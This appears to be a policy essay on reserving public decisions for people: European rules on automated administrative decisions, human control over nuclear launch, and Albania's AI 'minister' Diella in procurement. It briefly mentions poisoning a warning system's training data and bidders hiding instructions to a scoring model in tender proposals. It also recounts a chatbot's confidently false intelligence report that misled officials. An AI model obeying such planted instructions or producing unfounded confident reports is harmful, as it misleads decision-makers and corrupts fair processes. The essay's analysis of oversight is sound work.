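Congress wrote its rules on reserved work with contractors in mind, but some European legislatures have written rules about software. NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* (2025) explains that a member state may pass a law making exceptions to the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR if that law protects the people affected. A government that wants software to decide alone therefore needs a law specifying where this is allowed.

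### France: an appeal to a person

The French parliament used this exception broadly in 2018, in a bill that let public authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators referred the bill to the constitutional court before it became law. They argued that an authority deciding this way gives up its power to assess individual situations. They added that if the algorithm was self-learning, the authority would not even know which rules it had applied.

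The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, upheld the provision. It reasoned that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had set in advance, and that the authority still had to stay within existing law. The court also relied on three conditions for letting an algorithm decide alone:

- The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and explain its main features to the person on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, for example about national defence, the algorithm may not decide alone.
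- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone when it answers. A court can then review the decision and demand details of the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership.

Under these conditions, the benefits agency could let software refuse a claim for income support, but probably not a claim for disability benefit, because that would require health data. The conditions are the same however much judgment a claim requires. French law mainly reserves the appeal for people here, so a person considers the income-support claim only if the claimant contests the refusal.

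The court held that algorithms able to revise their own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision "sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement", that is, without control and validation by the body responsible for the processing. The ruling therefore does not ban self-learning algorithms outright, and an agency could presumably retrain its model every month if it validated each new version.

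The court derived this limit from a duty in the bill to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to the person. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), by the parliamentary rapporteur, had added the requirement to explain. The duty to explain may now matter more than the limit on self-revision. A language model normally does not change while in use, so it would not revise its own rules, but an agency would struggle to explain in detail why the model refused a particular claim.

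Since July 2020, a solely automated decision without the required notice has been void, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. But people who receive no notice may not know that an algorithm decided their case, so they may never learn that they could have the decision set aside. The same question includes a complaint that the family-benefit funds still seemed to display no notice.

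The national family-benefits fund, CNAF, also faces a court case over software that scores 13.8 million households by how likely they are to have been overpaid. In October 2024 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to stop using the scores. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal CNAF study from 2025 found that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. The claimants want the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case was still pending in early 2026.

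CNAF can argue that the software makes no decisions. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* explains that a human inspector sees the score and then chooses whether to open a check. If that choice is the only decision that counts, the conditions for solely automated decisions do not apply. But even when the inspector declines to check a household, the software has already singled it out. In the 2026 version, receiving minimum income support still raises a household's score. CNAF attributes this to the quarterly income declarations that recipients must make, which leave more room for error.

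The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses an earlier French case about a student union's access to the algorithms universities use in admissions. The dispute was not about whether an algorithm may make admissions decisions.

### Germany: discretion, with exceptions

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may fully automate an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice between lawful outcomes, such as whether to waive a repayment. A margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether a vague condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

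The section has been in force since January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. Public broadcasters are a simple example of its use. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a rule on the fee that funds public broadcasting, they may issue notices automatically only if this involves no discretion or margin of assessment, so reserving the task for an official would preserve very little human judgment.

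Where section 35a applies, discretionary decisions are a reserved function in the sense used earlier. An agency could not fully automate hardship waivers even if it proved that its software granted them more consistently than its staff did. A French agency could plausibly do so if it fixed the criteria in advance and met the other conditions.

The benefits agency might not be bound by section 35a, however. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that tax and social law have their own provisions, which allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority chooses whether to automate. If nobody reads the files, the software itself has to pick out the ones that need an official. Most of the German states have copied section 35a, and Guckelberger reports that scholars disagree about whether AI may issue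 administrative acts under it.

Section 35a also gives a legislature that wants automation a reason to remove discretion. If officials may now spare a family in hardship, parliament could comply with the section by replacing that power with a fixed income threshold and letting software apply it.

Article 33(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, is harder for a legislature to avoid. It requires that the permanent task of exercising sovereign powers be entrusted, as a rule, to members of the public service who owe the state service and loyalty under public law. Like the American rule on inherently governmental functions, it concerns which people may do the work. One could argue that software cannot exercise sovereign powers because it owes no loyalty. The reply, as in the American case, is that civil servants exercise the powers and the software is only their tool. Parliament seems to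 have accepted this, at least for decisions without discretion, when it adopted section 35a. The words "as a rule" also leave room for exceptions.

A person who receives an unlawful automated notice can challenge it, and an administrative court can annul it. But under general German administrative law she normally has to act within a short deadline, after which even an unlawful notice usually stands. The burden of challenging the notice therefore falls on the recipient, who may know the least about how the authority reached its decision.

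### Italy: the magistrate's decision

Italy reserves decisions according to the office that makes them. Law 132 of 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), took effect on 10 October 2025. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Italian prosecutors are also magistrates, so the rule covers their decisions as well as those of judges, and it makes no exception for simple cases. Article 15 makes binding a principle that the AI Act states only in a recital.

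Courts may still use AI to organise their services and simplify judicial work, under rules from the Ministry of Justice. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, the ordinary courts also need the ministry's authorisation to test or use any AI, and the ministry must first consult the national AI authorities. The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules has presumably prolonged this arrangement. It resembles human-in-command, but the government, not the judges, has the power to refuse a system. By choosing a research tool, the ministry could influence which precedents judges find. *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice* (De Robbio, 2026) lists AI-run research databases and the combination of AI with pressure for output among the risks to judicial independence.

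Article 14 covers public administration. Authorities may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person remains "l'unica responsabile", solely responsible, for the resulting measures. Read literally, this is stricter than section 35a, because an authority could not let AI issue even a routine fee notice alone. The authority could perhaps still use a simple program that falls outside the legal definition of AI. The same law leaves medical decisions to doctors and requires that a person's intellectual work prevail over the AI's in professions such as law.

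Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 sets a penalty, so a litigant who believes software decided her case must use the ordinary routes of appeal. Italian courts have had only a year to apply the law. Authorities must train their staff within existing budgets, although Article 14 depends on officials who can judge the AI's output for themselves.

### Adopting the machine's draft

Suppose that software drafts a refusal and an official signs it unchanged. In France, the decision arguably no longer rests solely on an algorithm, so leaving out the notice does not make it void. The notice is still required, because, as Vie publique explains, the duty also applies when an algorithm only helps to take a decision. In Germany, section 35a covers decisions issued entirely by automatic means, so it does not apply when an official is involved, even if the decision is discretionary. In Italy, a judge who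 adopts a draft judgment written by software has still formally made the decision that Article 15 reserves for judges.

A statement submitted to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, explains why that official may contribute little. A proposed result acts as an anchor, so people adjust too little away from it and tend to recall information that fits it. This may help explain the nominal review described earlier.

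Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 and its national safeguards could apply even to a decision that an official has signed, if officials almost always follow the software. But a claimant normally has only her own file, and she would need evidence from many files to show this.

Defenders of these laws can point to the duty to give reasons. An official who must explain a refusal in writing has to connect the facts to the law, and an appeal body can check whether she did. This check would expose a draft that overlooked a payslip or cited an invented precedent. German courts can also annul a discretionary decision because the official did not exercise her discretion at all, even if the outcome would otherwise have been lawful. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring that a person think about the case.

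It is hard to prove that an official did the weighing, because courts look for it mainly in the written reasons, and a language model can write those as easily here as for an American regulation. The duty to give reasons also has gaps where automation is most common. Ludwigs and Velling note that German procedural law makes exceptions to the duties to hear the person and to give reasons, apparently for acts issued with automatic equipment. These exceptions make sense for fee notices that differ only in the amount, but the more decisions they cover, the less the duty to give reasons can protect human judgment.

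The defenders also point to personal liability. Someone who is solely responsible for a refusal has a reason to read the file, and an Italian official could cite her "autonomy and decision-making power" under Article 14 if a manager pressed her to sign faster. But if she has only seconds per file, sole responsibility puts her in the moral crumple zone described earlier. Article 15 has no similar clause on responsibility for judges, whose liability depends on other law.

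Both replies are fairly good at preventing errors, because they make it riskier to sign a bad draft. They do much less to stop someone from signing a sound draft without considering it. Article 15 reserves the assessment of facts and evidence to a magistrate, not just responsibility for the result, so a litigant could reasonably feel cheated by a judge who adopted a correct draft unread, even though an appeal court would have little reason to overturn the judgment.

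It would help if authorities kept the AI-generated draft with the signed decision, so that a court or auditor could see what officials changed across many files. Article 14 may provide a basis for this, since it requires Italian authorities to make their use of AI traceable. But it does not expressly require them to keep drafts, and it does not cover the courts.

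## Keeping nuclear launch decisions with people

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the reserved function with the widest declared support. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people should make it. A president who orders a nuclear strike because software has reported incoming missiles has still formally made the decision, just as an Italian judge does by signing a machine's draft, but the president has minutes rather than weeks to look into the matter.

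### What the nuclear powers have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear doctrine, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to work done before the decision.

The best-known pledge, made by US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024, is narrower. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The pledge covers the decision itself but not what leads up to it.

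The following month, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. One of these safeguards is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which means that someone must do something, such as turn a key, before a weapon can be launched. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate. Another safeguard is the validation of messages from command authorities, which lets a crew tell a real order from a forged one.

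Section 1638 bans nothing and sets no penalty. It assumes that the president decides and concerns how people carry out the decision, so an AI system that advised the president to launch would not breach it. Congress also welcomed AI that could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control", which is more than the text guarantees. A Senate bill, summarised in the U.S. Congress' *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would go further by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, but it too would apply only to the final step.

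The broader promise remained in place after the change of government in Washington. France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), also delivered on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, reaffirmed "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. It did not define which actions are critical or how much a person must do to count as involved. A year later, India's delegate told a UN committee that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

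### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links and procedures through which a state runs its nuclear forces. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico assured delegates that the resolution created no new mechanism or process.

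None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although several had already committed to most of what it demanded. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, Britain and America objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and China gave a similar reason. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

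The objection about benefits has some merit. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland, which voted in favour, thought the text could have covered in more detail how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. One such benefit would be software that recognised a false alarm faster than an officer could. But a state can want that software and still accept human control over it, so the objection does not explain a vote against the whole text.

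Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their conduct. The vote on a broader resolution about military AI supports this. According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and France, the United Kingdom and China neither opposed it nor abstained. That resolution mainly arranged an exchange of views, whereas the nuclear one set out what a few specified types of state should do and publish.

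The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for autumn 2026. It had also asked the parties to relevant treaties to reach common understandings at their meetings. The most obvious of these meetings, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### From sensor to order

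A launch decision comes at the end of a chain of steps. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. Computers turn these signals into a warning of where a missile was launched and where it is heading. Officers then advise the leader on how certain the warning is, what the other side seems to intend, which responses remain possible and how much time is left to decide. The leader decides, and crews carry out any authenticated order.

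The Biden–Xi wording reserves the final decision for people, and section 1638 requires human action to carry it out. A state could automate the sensors, the warning and the advice and still keep both commitments. The three Western powers' formula and the UN resolution also cover earlier steps, but the formula depends on terms it does not define, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

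Machine errors are also hardest to rule out in the earlier links. Mennesson and Harjani point out that little data exists to train or test such systems, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could poison the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. Operators under pressure are also at risk of automation bias.

### Petrov's post

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signaled an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop on nuclear use presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

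Petrov, however, worked at the warning stage, and Soviet leaders would have decided whether to launch. A government could replace his post with software and still say truthfully that people control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The most famous argument for the pledge therefore concerns a job that the Biden–Xi version does not protect.

Petrov's judgement was useful because he had information the computer did not use. In later interviews he said that a real first strike would have involved far more than the handful of missiles on his screen, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. Such information can matter because an alarm alone may be weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm about once in ten years. Over a thousand years it would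 give roughly 100 false alarms and one true one, so an officer who knew only that the alarm had sounded should put the chance of an attack at about 1%.

Now suppose engineers reduce false alarms to one in a thousand years. About half of all alarms would then signal a real attack. The system would be much more reliable, but the officer's task would be harder, because he could no longer presume that an alarm was false and would probably never have seen one before.

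He would need a second source that fails for different reasons. In the first version of the example, suppose ground radar detects nearly every real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a hundred. If the radar confirmed the alarm, the probability of a real attack would rise from 1% to about 50%. If it detected nothing, the probability would fall almost to zero. A second program that analysed the same satellite data might add no information, however confident its output looked. The person making the final decision has the same problem if every report she receives is based on one machine's reading.

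One success is also weak evidence of how often officers would judge correctly. People remember Petrov because he was right, and from the Soviet point of view, dismissing a real attack would have been a catastrophe.

### The Chinese ship

A case from 2026 tests human control when the people making decisions are given information from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

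The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the fullest account of what CNN's sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the error.

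The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the underlying intelligence answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. A source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, and no one was considering a nuclear strike.

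People took part at every stage, however, choosing the data, circulating the report and planning the operation. If this had been intelligence for a nuclear decision, the Western powers could have argued that they had kept "human control and involvement" in informing it. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the AI put the finding into the standard format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. A commander might have compared the intercepts with the manifest, but they had been merged into one confident conclusion.

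Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. Her point about bad analysts is a fair reason not to blame the chatbot alone, since a careless analyst could have misread the manifest without it. But one of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and some officials said analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster.

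Defenders of keeping a human as the last link can reply that this worked, since officials found the error and the operation stopped. How they found it is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the check was routine or lucky. They also had time. Officials can delay an interception at sea while they check where a claim came from, and a commander can recall aircraft. But an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, the leader has only part of that time to decide, and nobody can recall a missile launched in reply.

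Reserving the final launch decision for a person would be more useful if a rule also governed the information that person receives. Every report could state which parts a machine produced, and a warning could require confirmation from a source that the same system had not processed. Neither step would take the decision away from the leader or prevent the military from using AI.

### Checking a promise about software

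A government that doubted a rival's pledge to keep launch decisions with people could not inspect the rival's command software. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but whether a warning goes to a general or straight to a launch program depends on code in some of a state's most secret computers. Opening them to inspectors would show a rival how to disable or deceive them. Even a successful inspection would give little lasting assurance, because technicians could install different software the next day.

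Physical arrangements are somewhat easier to observe. If two officers must turn keys in a bunker to launch missiles, foreign visitors could watch them do so in an exercise. The visitors would learn that people can launch the missiles this way, but they could not rule out other ways or learn where the officers get their warning of an attack.

The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to publish their policies and, "without prejudice to national security", to tell other governments voluntarily how they apply them, which is much less than inspection. Mennesson and Harjani note that governments have yet to settle what human control means here, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable for systems that states keep secret.

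Published policies still have some use. An officer instructed to remove the human step can cite them, and so can a legislator who asks about the instruction. But these domestic checks are weakest in states where officers and legislators cannot safely object.

### Why states could agree on this

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches can hold without verification if each side would want to keep it anyway. If a rival secretly let software launch its missiles, a state with nuclear missiles on submarines would gain little by doing the same. Its submarines would probably survive a first strike, so its leader could wait for confirmation of an attack and still retaliate. Automatic launch would mainly add a way of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and the state that made the mistake would probably suffer the retaliation. For such a state, keeping a person in charge is the better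 choice whatever the rival does. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, since few would willingly give up the greatest power they hold.

This reasoning is weaker for a government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even then. By most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker, but fear of such a strike is a motive to automate that step too. Neighbouring countries whose missiles could reach each other within minutes have a similar motive.

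States face different incentives at the warning stage, just before the launch decision. Better warning software may give a leader several more minutes to think, and a state that refused it while its rival used it could fall behind. Public pledges of human control are firmest about the launch decision itself, where states give up the least by honoring them.

In conventional war, speed often brings an advantage. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, in a barrage enabled by Maven, an AI command system. They would presumably have struck fewer if commanders had insisted on a long human assessment of each target. A mistaken air strike also mostly harms people in the country it hits, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that ordered it.

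The United States has been less willing to accept limits outside the nuclear field. It supported the broader UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against it. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote the US argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

Most civilian functions are more like the air strike than the nuclear launch. A benefits agency that automates its refusals saves on salaries immediately, while most of the harm from its mistakes falls on the people it wrongly refuses. The agency therefore has no reason of its own to keep people in charge that compares with a nuclear state's.

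## Albania's AI minister and the case for keeping political office human

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella, after the Albanian word for sun, as a member of his next cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said that Diella would manage and award every public tender and so keep the process free of corruption. The government did not explain who would supervise the system or how it would prevent manipulation.

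Diella had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, since January 2025, helping people find and obtain official documents. The government created it in cooperation with Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Its avatar is a woman in Albanian folk dress with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha is suing the government because she says she never consented to this. The head of the government's media agency called the lawsuit "meaningless", according to Tirana Times.

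The opposition leader Sali Berisha, quoted by Channels TV, asked: "Who will control Diella?"

### A minister in name

President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September 2025, the first official document on Diella, gave the virtual minister no powers. It appointed Rama and made him responsible for the minister's "creation and functioning", in Manila Bulletin's (2025) English wording. When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reports. Three days later he approved a 16-member cabinet, and DW notes that Diella was not among its members. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* nevertheless described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry led by Diella. Two weeks after the announcement, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* judged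 the system "not really part of the government".

Parliament approved the new government's programme on 18 September with 82 votes out of 140. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Members voted on the programme as a whole, not on whether software should award contracts.

The opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. It argued that only parliament may create a structure of ministerial rank, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). The case was therefore partly about who is in command, because Rama and the president had decided by decree what the opposition thought parliament should decide.

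The court dismissed the request, signed by 39 members, on 8 October 2026 and announced its decision on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the reasons. The contested provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would review a law. The members also had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of the president, the cabinet and parliament, because they had not identified a power of their own that the decrees infringed. Finally, the decrees did not appoint Diella to the cabinet. The court described it as an AI platform without legal personality that cannot act independently.

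Diella was not legally a minister, so the constitution's rules on who may become one did not apply to it, and Rama could go on using the title.

The ruling leaves open whether the decrees were constitutional. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the request failed because of the limits on the court's jurisdiction. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck out the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). A third judge agreed with the dismissal but objected that the majority had ruled on questions nobody had raised, which might block later challenges on those questions as already decided.

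The majority also set out principles for AI in government. Software cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official. Its use needs a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. The official or body that holds the power remains responsible, and 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that this covers every action carried out through an AI system. These principles let software prepare decisions but reserve all public power for its human holders, much as Italian law reserves judgments for magistrates. It is unclear how far they would bind anyone, since the court stated them in a case it dismissed.

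### What the system does in tenders

A year after the announcement, Diella's role in procurement was still mostly a plan. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, cites findings by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that Diella's role in tenders was unclear and that officials had only just drafted the technical specifications. On 7 October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026).

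Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that on 17 November the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, with a video message from the avatar. A central purchasing operator will conduct tenders for state institutions. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Rama said that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to gather papers for every bid. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that the video message claimed more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. Those figures seem to describe the assistant's original work for citizens, and the message presents procurement as something Diella will contribute to.

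None of these reports describes a contract that Diella has awarded. Rama's plan has shrunk from a system that awards every tender to one that checks and prepares files, presumably for people who make the award. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it by hand, contrary to what the government had first announced.

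Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for Information Society, over suspected tender-rigging. Its director is under house arrest, ABC Color reports. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the authorities have seized more than €40 million, that no court has yet convicted anyone, and that Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders. The case suggests one answer to Berisha's question, because the agency suspected of rigging tenders built the system that was supposed to prevent it. It is not evidence against the software itself.

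### Advisers and candidates elsewhere

The United Arab Emirates gave its AI system a more modest title than minister. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies. The system would analyse decisions as they came up and give technical advice.

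Such an adviser could easily have more influence than Diella has had so far. Ministers who receive its analysis on every item may start their discussion from it, and because cabinets meet in private, outsiders could not tell how often the ministers departed from it. Albania has a smaller version of this idea. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for each Socialist member of parliament (McCarthy Tétrault, 2025). Whoever configures them could affect what a whole governing party reads about a bill.

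People have also tried to put AI systems on the ballot. AlgorithmWatch traces the idea to 2017, when the Russian YouTuber Evgeny Rodionov organised a petition for Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa, to run for president. Nothing indicates that he tried to submit the candidacy. In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", using an AI version of himself to answer voters and help form his policies. He received fewer than 200 votes. Had he won, Endacott would have taken the seat himself and could have ignored the software. Brighton's voters could reject the idea, whereas Rama presented his minister four months after the Albanian election.

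### Bribes and scoring rules

The case for giving political office to a machine starts with the record of human officials. Albania ranks 80th out of 180 countries in the corruption index that Channels TV cites. The mayor of Tirana, once close to Rama, spent months in pretrial detention on suspicion of money laundering and of corruption in awarding public contracts. Berisha, who calls Diella unconstitutional, has himself faced accusations of graft. A fair comparison is between the software and the officials a country actually has, not an ideal civil servant.

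A program has no relatives among the bidders. It can apply the same criteria to every bid and compare tenders across the whole country, which may expose firms that take turns winning. In a speech in Berlin, the government had the avatar describe its mission as moving decisions from "intuition based to evidence based".

However, someone still has to decide how the software scores the evidence. Suppose that two firms bid to build a bypass. Firm A asks for €9 million and receives 70 points out of 100 for quality, while firm B asks for €10 million and receives 85. A common method gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so A gets 100 and B gets 90. The result then depends on the weights:

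| Weight of price / quality | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 91 | 88.5 | A |
| 50% / 50% | 85 | 87.5 | B |

Even when a formula scores the bids, a firm can bribe the official who chooses the weights. EU law generally requires the weights to be published before firms bid, which prevents late changes, but an official who already knows the strengths of a friend's firm can choose weights that favor it. The official can also write specifications that only one firm meets, or let the winner raise its price after signing. If a language model reads the proposals and awards the quality points, a bidder can also try something that costs less than a bribe, which is hiding instructions to the model in its proposal.

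Fortune noted that the opposition had not explained how the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but the weights are one way it could. A blog post published by European Western Balkans (2025) argues more broadly that patronage networks could work more efficiently behind a façade of innovation, in a country with no independent watchdog to examine the system.

Automation thus leaves fewer people worth bribing and makes each of them more valuable to bribe. This could be an improvement, because a few rule-writers and engineers are easier to watch than hundreds of local officials. But that depends on a body outside the government watching them, and the same blog post argues that Albania lacks one.

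### Who answers for the contract

People who want political office to stay human usually begin with accountability: whoever uses public power should have to answer for it, and the public should be able to remove her. A minister who is dismissed loses her income and reputation, and one who takes a bribe can go to prison. She knows this when a firm offers her money. The case of Tirana's mayor supports both this argument and Rama's. Prosecutors could detain the mayor as a suspect, which they could not have done to a program.

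Switching off an AI minister punishes nobody, and it changes little if the same people replace it with a similar system. The public needs to be able to remove whoever chose its instructions, even if software is easier to remove than a human minister because it has no allies in parliament and needs no trial. In a video shown to parliament in September 2025, the government had the avatar point out that the constitution refers to duties and accountability, not to flesh and blood, but software cannot itself be held accountable.

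The decree names Rama as the person responsible. He arguably exposed himself more than he would have by appointing a human procurement minister, whom he could have dismissed after a scandal. Yet ABC Color reported a year later that no named person answers for Diella's decisions. Both can be true, because answering for how a system runs is different from answering for a particular contract. Suppose a small firm loses the bypass contract because Diella's file wrongly shows that it owes taxes. On the court's principles, the purchasing operator answers for the award and cannot blame the software, while Rama answers for the system that held the file. Each has some reason to blame the other. Voters can judge Rama only once every four years, when they will also be thinking about other issues, such as pensions and membership of the European Union.

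This argument shows that a human must hold the office and have real control over the tool. It does not show that a human must score the bids, which its defenders may also want. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see, so a person can be answerable for a tender without having compared the bids.

### Reasons from someone in the same position

Another argument is that a government relying on opaque algorithms can lose legitimacy even as its results improve. The philosopher John Danaher makes this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He adapts David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund held that people who would decide better than the rest aren't thereby entitled to rule, because others can reasonably reject their claim to authority. Danaher adds that people cannot take part in, or judge, a process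 they cannot follow. He is pessimistic about the remedies, because resisting the algorithms would give up their benefits and he doubts that people could be helped to keep up with them.

How far this applies to a tender depends on the software. The formula in the bypass example is also an algorithm, but firm A can check it with a calculator. If a model scores two long proposals at 70 and 85 points, firm A cannot check how the model arrived at those numbers, even if it supplies reasons. By promising manual checks, Rama concedes much of Danaher's point. He said he hoped people would come to believe that there are "rightful winners and deserving losers" once the losers had examined every page. That requires someone who can score a road design from the documents without the model.

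Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person a decision affects, because its members must be able to tell whether power is being used legitimately and with proper authority. This seems right for procurement, since taxpayers who never bid have the most at stake in an overpriced bypass. A letter to the losing firm would not satisfy Lazar's requirement, but publishing the bids, the weights and the scores might partly satisfy it.

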